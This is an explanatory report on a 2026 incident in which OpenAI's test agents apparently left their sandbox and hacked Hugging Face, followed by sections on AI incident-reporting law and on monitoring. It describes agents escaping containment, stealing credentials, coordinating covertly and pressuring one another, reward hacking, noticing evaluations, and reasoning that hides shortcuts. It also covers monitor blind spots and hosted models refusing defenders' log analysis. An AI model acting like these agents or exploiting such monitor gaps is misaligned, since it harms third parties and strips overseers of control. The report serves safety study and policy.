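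To find out what the agents had done, the company wanted to use AI models to review more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models that run on their developers' servers. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

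Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the logs, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

The same filters also stop some attackers, so this would be a weak argument against safeguards, and the company did not present it as one. Developers could keep the filters and approve defenders in advance. OpenAI has such a scheme but admitted Hugging Face only after the attack. Even with approval, using a hosted model would have meant sending stolen credentials to another company. A victim can avoid that by running a large model itself, but a smaller one might not have the hardware.

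### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. It did not know that its own agents were responsible.

Agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity there, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them.

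On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

### How long detection took, and why

The alert of 19 July came 54 days after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission and 8 days after the main intrusion began. OpenAI took another day to connect the alert to the intrusion. Hugging Face, which was watching for intruders, found and expelled the agents in a little over two days.

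The agents that got out in May were doing different work, so the 54 days were not one continuous attack. OpenAI also knew about some of the activity before that period ended. The alert of 27 June reached responders who understood that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. They had the information to stop the run but did not think the activity was serious enough. If detection means that someone able to stop the activity had found it, the delay was arguably only 32 days.

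OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and looks for signs of trouble. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and the software might do worse on new kinds of behaviour. The security team would also have had to act on the alert for it to help.

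Different people saw different early signs. One team saw the message board and internet access in May, and the staff on call learned about the board in June. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a break-in to one service, repaired that service and let the tests resume. They might have kept the tests paused if they had known that agents were repeatedly looking for ways out and telling each other what worked. OpenAI accepts that the early signs should have led to a faster response, and has since written clearer rules for raising concerns and stopping a run. In late August, it was still reviewing why the warnings had not had more effect.

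### What drove the agents

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to several causes, starting with the missing safeguards. In experiments after the incident, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. This is reassuring about ordinary use. But it also suggests that the models still have the tendency and the instructions suppress it, which is a concern if someone leaves the instructions out.

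Training had rewarded some of the same behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it thinks this taught them to cooperate through improvised channels.

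Many agents also had tasks that they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been answered correctly by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some may just be very hard, but ExploitGym's creators think that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the board. The agents had not been taught to stop and report that a task was broken.

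Agents on the board took on each other's goals. One agent paused after writing that it should not harm real systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. The mistake resembles prompt injection, except that no outside attacker wrote the text.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the test's scoring program. Early accounts from both companies had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But in their reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in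 solutions or other agents' records. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the two motives overlapped and an AI model classified the agents.

OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that breaking into Hugging Face's servers was "clearly unethical" and left the board. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited objections. It dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. OpenAI reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

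Such restraint was rare. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, many after writing that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that three to six agents considered alerting a person and none tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. Giving agents an easy way to contact a person would at least fix the lack of a way to report.

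### Misuse, malfunction or loss of control

The intrusion was a malfunction rather than misuse, because no person chose Hugging Face as a target and the agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. OpenAI has not published the exact wording of those instructions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but Wijk and colleagues describe the restriction as clear.

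Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that talk of an AI acting on its own takes some of the blame off the company, when people had decided to switch off the safeguards. He was right about the blame, because a company can be responsible for an action that none of its staff ordered. People at OpenAI also left the tests unmonitored and restarted them after the outage. But Cools also said that the system had followed its instructions, which evidence published since then contradicts. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in the same article that the system had carried out the hack by itself.

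The intrusion was probably a loss of control in the wider sense, because the agents pursued a goal that nobody intended, but not in the narrow sense, because people could still stop them. For 11 days, from 8 to 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped agents that were reaching the internet but did not know that it needed to.

### Similar incidents in 2026

Related cases suggest that parts of the intrusion are fairly common, although OpenAI describes it as the result of a rare combination of circumstances. The day before it admitted its role, OpenAI announced that it had paused a different pre-release model after the model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios'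 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the Meta case and in Anthropic's accidental internet connections, people had set up the isolation wrongly, so the agents did not have to defeat it.

Another group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them, but this denial does not cover its executives. The case suggests that developers may have had other incidents they have not disclosed.

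METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Like other incident counts, this one does not show how often agents misbehave, and many of the cases were probably much milder than the July intrusion.

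### A warning shot or an ordinary failure

OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together without permission and do dangerous things that nobody told them to do. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, writes in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the case more as an ordinary failure of containment. Its lessons, which predate the incident, are that organisations should isolate untrusted code, limit what each program can reach and watch how people and programs use credentials. Much of the evidence fits this reading. Many of OpenAI's agents had shared a single credential, the service they all used was connected to the internet, and Hugging Face users had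 left their own credentials in public. A human intruder could have exploited all three weaknesses. Schneier on Security compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 much faster than its author had intended.

Better security would probably have prevented this intrusion. But after OpenAI repaired the weakness it found on 5 July, its agents found another way out within hours of the restart. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect security controls alone to be insufficient as agents become more capable. Containment also does not make agents less willing to attack, and hundreds joined this attack even though many of them had described it as outside their task. An agent with the same tendencies could do similar damage in a job that requires internet access and cannot be done in a sandbox.

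## What counts as an AI incident and when it must be reported

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May 2026 and broke into Hugging Face in July. Whether OpenAI had to report either event to a government depends on the legal definition of an incident, which differs between laws.

### Hazards, near misses, incidents and emergencies

In the broad sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage prescriptions. A software update that lets the agent change doses without a doctor's approval creates a hazard, something that could plausibly lead to harm. If the agent then multiplies a dose by ten and a nurse notices in time, the hospital has had a near miss. If a patient takes the drug and falls ill, the event is an incident in the narrow sense, because someone was harmed. If the same fault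 poisons patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, it is an emergency.

Official definitions of near misses and hazards overlap. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an EU code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harms such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition also covers near misses.

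An AI "emergency" has no agreed threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) uses the term for catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 grade incidents at four levels of severity instead of setting a single threshold.

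In these terms, the unauthorised internet access in May was a hazard, or perhaps a near miss. The July intrusion was an incident because the agents took private code and credentials from another company, but it fell far short of an emergency.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

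OpenAI could have shared information in May by telling other developers that its agents were leaving each other notes on an internal service. Telling the European Commission about the July intrusion was closer to reporting. Stopping the tests on 19 July was part of the response. A report would not have stopped the tests, and the Forum warns governments not to assume that a duty to report gives anyone the ability to respond.

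The Forum runs its own scheme for sharing information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, under an agreement its members signed in March 2025. The scheme began with Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they learn only to improve safety and security. The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements but does not describe any. Hugging Face, the company that the agents attacked, was not among the six, so even prompt sharing through the scheme might not have warned it.

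### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
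- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category requires no actual harm, and it doesn't cover deception during tests designed to bring it out. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the theft to California.

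New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same four categories, and the main difference is the deadline. California gives developers 15 days from discovery, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

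The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets exact deadlines. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

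A separate EU duty covers "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is used for. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it will start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. These later dates do not affect the duty on general-purpose models.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Ted Lieu, would require companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days and would let the government order a shutdown. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds have no harm threshold: interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

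| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury after weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception that raises catastrophic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026; terms as signed in 2025 |
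| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; the code is voluntary |
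| AI Kill Switch bill (US) | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; interference with shutdown; concealment; loss of control | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop | Secretary of Homeland Security | 15 days from becoming aware | Proposed; text of 13 July 2026 |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but its law sets no fine for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. Fines under the EU Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

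### The July intrusion under California and EU law

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. If the event qualified under every rule and every reporting period began that day, reports would have been due by 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code, and 4 August under SB 53 and the House bill. New York's law was not yet in force, and the House bill was only a proposal.

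The intrusion probably did not meet California's definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and nothing published suggests damage close to $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception, but the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about getting around OpenAI's controls, so it is doubtful that they deceived the company. The exception for tests would probably not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which gives a developer a lot of discretion over its own case.

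OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The July intrusion closely fits that description.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges a public nuisance and a breach of its Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A duty to report would not have addressed the complaint about testing, because a company can test a model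 carelessly and still report the resulting incident on time.

The EU code fits the intrusion much better, since it names cyberattacks and covers a model's whole life cycle. The Act is less clear. None of its four outcomes is a cyberattack as such, though stealing private data might breach fundamental-rights law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before they go on the market. That would exclude the internal research model behind most of the attack, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available and ran a few of the agents. If every agent had used the research model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

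OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' intrusions before the public knew, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office has since opened an investigation into both companies and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

### Gaps in the Kill Switch bill

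The intrusion looks like a loss-of-control scenario, but the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test.

OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of the test, since the agents were still trying to pass it when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could reply that the test was limited to its sandbox and never included Hugging Face's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which gives the government's argument some support. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a court could accept either reading.

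Excluding tests is reasonable because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them and might test less if they had to report every instance. Congress could keep the exclusion for events that stay inside the test environment and require a report whenever a model affects a system outside it.

It is also unclear whether the incident falls within the bill's limits on companies and systems. A company is covered if it operates a qualifying AI system, offers "such technology" to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI would meet these conditions if "such technology" means its AI systems in general. If the phrase means the particular system involved, the research model falls outside the bill, because OpenAI never offered it to customers or earned anything from it. GPT-5.6 Sol happened to be involved too, which might again bring the incident within the rules.

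Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and so could decide whether internal models are covered. The bill does not let the Secretary change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to correct the testing exclusion. The text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, so Lieu could not have written it with this case in mind.

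### Tying incidents to a developer's safety claims

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a safety case before releasing a frontier system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. Any later event that weakens a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours.

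For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a person without security training attack a power grid. If the developer finds such a person using the model for an attack, that undermines the claim and the developer must report it, even if the attack fails. Ortega thinks this is easier to apply than the OECD's definition, because staff can compare an event with a written claim instead of guessing whether it "could plausibly" lead to a disaster.

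Other dangerous industries already report precursors to harm. In 2024, a US nuclear plant notified its regulator that a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, although there was no threat of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, whether or not anyone falls ill.

This rule could have produced the earliest warning if it had applied to OpenAI's tests. If OpenAI had claimed that its sandboxes kept agents off the internet, it would have had to report the May escape within a day of noticing it, more than six weeks before the main intrusion. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems. He notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use too, and the July intrusion is a strong argument for requiring them.

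The proposal also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because an event counts as an incident only if it weakens a claim they made. Ortega suggests that a government agency could review each safety case and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would close the loophole, but some guesswork would return, because staff would have to decide whether an event is relevant to an "unacceptable" risk. He also doesn't specify how much an event must weaken a claim to count.

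### Broad or narrow, early or accurate

The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow definitions because too many reports could hide the serious ones. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year, 30 of them important, and can investigate 50. If it chose at random, it would find one or two of the important ones. It could find many more of them if developers graded their reports by severity, as the Chinese guidelines do, so better sorting could partly solve the problem of too many reports.

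The Forum prefers voluntary sharing of near misses and early warnings. Developers may speak more freely if a warning does not start a legal process. But voluntary sharing depends on a company recognising that a warning matters, which OpenAI failed to do before the July intrusion. The Forum's members also have an interest in a narrow reporting duty, since they would have to comply with a broader one. The EU code is a middle position, under which developers report patterns of near misses only where the near misses seem connected to a serious incident. A developer with many near misses and no serious incident therefore has nothing to report.

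The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. In the July intrusion, both companies at first misjudged what the agents were looking for. A report in the first days would have repeated that mistake, but the authorities would still have learned that agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into another company.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* splits the report into stages. The first version covers what happened, whom it harmed and what the developer is doing about it. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report that includes the causes is due within 60 days of the resolution. California and New York require even less at the start: the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use of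 a model. A company can supply that within 72 hours, so New York's shorter deadline seems reasonable.

### Confidential reports and public lessons

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the House bill would similarly protect non-public information. Reports may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, and companies will probably write more frankly if competitors cannot read them. But other developers and possible victims may then learn nothing about an incident. If a developer's model attacks an organisation, none of these reporting rules requires the developer to warn that organisation, though data-breach laws may.

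Both states will publish anonymised summaries, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Few companies train frontier models, so a detailed summary could reveal which company it describes, but a vague summary would teach the others little. A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing the technical lesson, such as how agents escaped a common type of sandbox, once developers have had time to fix the flaw.

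Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI complained that California's lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. OpenAI had published far more about its failure than most companies do, so the lawsuit may lead others to conclude that openness is risky. But if reports could never be used in court, a careless company could protect itself by reporting its own failures.

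### What the counts leave out

Official channels have produced very little public information so far. California accepts reports from developers and the public through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the state gives no running total there. The European Commission has confirmed only individual cases.

In one incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Four outside investigators attributed 14,666 changes made on 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July to 3,103 agents. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was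 in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported, so the lack of a report does not by itself show that OpenAI broke the law.

Unofficial counts are larger but hard to compare. California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", while METR counted 44. The two counts were made for different purposes, and the attorney general was suing. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on news coverage, so it favours events that journalists can see. The wiki case became public partly because the agents left their messages on pages that anyone could read. If agents did the same on a company's private server, the incident might never be recorded in a database.

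Better monitoring can also make a developer look worse. Suppose one company has 50 incidents, detects 80% of them and reports all 40. Another has 200 incidents, detects 10% of them and reports all 20. The first company appears twice as dangerous, although the second has four times as many incidents. Disclosures also tend to come in clusters. Anthropic announced intrusions by its models nine days after OpenAI disclosed intrusions by its own, and Meta followed in August. A rise in reported incidents may mean companies have started checking their old records.

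Regulators can reduce this distortion by looking for incidents themselves. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers, some of them about safety, security and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office can fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers and can test a model itself if the answers are not enough. It also runs an anonymous channel for employees and contractors, which could reveal incidents that a company noticed but decided not to report. Neither method will find an incident that nobody at the company has detected.

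## Monitoring models for signs of misuse or malfunction

A developer must notice an incident before it can report or stop it. Monitoring means recording what a model and its users do and checking the records for signs of harm. It can also catch behaviour that tests miss, because ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it examined.

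### What there is to watch, and who can watch it

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can examine each request and the account that sent it. This is the main way to catch misuse. The developer learns little from one question about how firewalls work, but hundreds of questions about different hospitals' firewalls, from accounts opened on the same day, would justify a closer look. Requests are much less useful for detecting malfunctions, which often begin with a harmless task. They are also less useful when the assigned task itself looks dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the filters the company uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, a hacking test, as unsafe. But any honest attempt at such a test would probably trigger these filters, so the flags might not have shown which agents had left the test.

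An agent's actions often reveal more than the request it was given. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission before it takes effect. When OpenAI tried this on records from the July intrusion, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Other problems appear only over a long series of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company began monitoring whole sequences of actions after a long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. Monitoring actions also reveals honest mistakes, such as one in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, where an agent switched off security alerts because it misread an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them.

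Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text can reveal a plan before the model carries it out and help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate shortcut. Developers can also use activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal calculations. Outsiders rarely have access to these calculations or to a closed model's full reasoning, so the developer has to do most of this monitoring.

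Ordinary security tools record which machines connect to each other and who uses each password or key. They work whether the intruder is a person or any kind of AI model, and such tools raised OpenAI's alerts on 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI is now adding sensors to individual machines and setting decoys. A decoy might be a fake password that no legitimate program has a reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. However, an agent with a valid password looks much like the password's owner in these records, and the records rarely show why something happened.

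Sometimes the first sign comes from a victim. People familiar with the July investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only after someone had notified the FBI (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that the public knew about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. Users' reactions can reveal smaller failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to study how people respond to an AI system, which can uncover misbehaviour nobody had thought to look for. But these signs appear after something has gone wrong, and a victim may not know that an AI was involved or whose it was.

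When someone privately runs an open-weight model or a stolen copy of a closed one, the developer cannot see how it is used. If the person rents chips, the cloud company may know who is paying and how much computing they use. Otherwise, the first outsider able to notice an attack may be the victim, through its own network records.

### Why rare events are hard to catch

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Every day it raises 9 or 10 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the developer needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. These reviewers may well become careless after the first few hundred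 false alarms.

Catching all 10 harmful sessions would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because there would be 900 fewer false alarms a day.

A second check can reduce false alarms even more. Suppose a slower, more thorough reviewer examines everything the monitor flags, keeps 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. That leaves about 9 real alerts and 50 false ones, which two people could check in a day. However, the developer misses about 10% of the harmful sessions instead of 5%. The calculation assumes that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the monitor. If the same harmless sessions confuse both, most of the false alarms will remain.

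The developer could instead monitor fewer sessions. Suppose 50,000 of the sessions involve agents with hacking tools, and 8 of the 10 harmful sessions are among them. Monitoring only those 50,000 would produce 7 or 8 real alerts and about 50 false ones, but would miss the other two harmful sessions. OpenAI had a similar gap in July, when its software for reading models' reasoning did not cover the ExploitGym tests and so could not detect anything in them, however accurate it was.

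OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers of checks. Activation probes come first and are tuned to miss less, which causes some false alarms. A model then reviews what the probes flag, and if it also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the session's wider history. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the session with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. Frontier training runs and internal Codex sessions go straight to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

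Developers cannot easily tell how much such a system misses. OpenAI's next layer of monitoring also checks a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. The monitor in the example misses one harmful session every two days on average, so a 5% sample would include a missed session only about once every 40 days, and the next check would still have to recognise it. OpenAI accepts that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect, so it also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Outside testers have found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since widened its coverage.

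### Getting an alert in time

A correct alert is of little use if it comes after the damage. In March 2026, OpenAI reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions only after they had ended, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). That is fast enough to study how agents behave, but too slow to stop an attack. The agents in July took under 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face server to several groups of machines, so a daily check could have come too late. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI now checks frontier training runs and internal Codex sessions at the end of each turn, and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

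Every extra check that reduces false alarms also takes time. A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by handling alerts according to their urgency. It might send a suspected theft of model weights straight to a person, but let suspected cheating on a coding task wait for a thorough review. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, cannot be undone, so they have to be checked beforehand, even though this slows the agent down.

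In August, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring at that time would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitors. These monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

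These reconstructions are OpenAI's own, and it has not published any independent validation of the replay. OpenAI had also tuned its monitor to this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, which makes the result less impressive. The July intrusion was also a fairly easy case, because a monitor had to catch only one of hundreds of agents to raise the alarm. A single agent that wrote very little would be harder to detect.

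A case from September is better evidence because it happened while the monitors were running. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring can therefore catch a real event quickly, but one success does not show how many similar events it missed. A quick response also depends on the people who receive the alert, since those who investigated the 27 June warning let the tests continue.

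### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Much of this monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the word "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it is going to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

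A model's written reasoning has never been a complete record of how it reaches an answer. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, according to Exame. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These figures may overstate the problem, because later research found that a hint can influence the written reasoning even when the model doesn't mention it.

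Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

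If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number taken silently roughly quadrupled. Anyone who counted only mentions of shortcuts would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The exact percentages may not apply to other models, but the result makes sense, because a model can avoid such a penalty either by behaving better or by leaving something out of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

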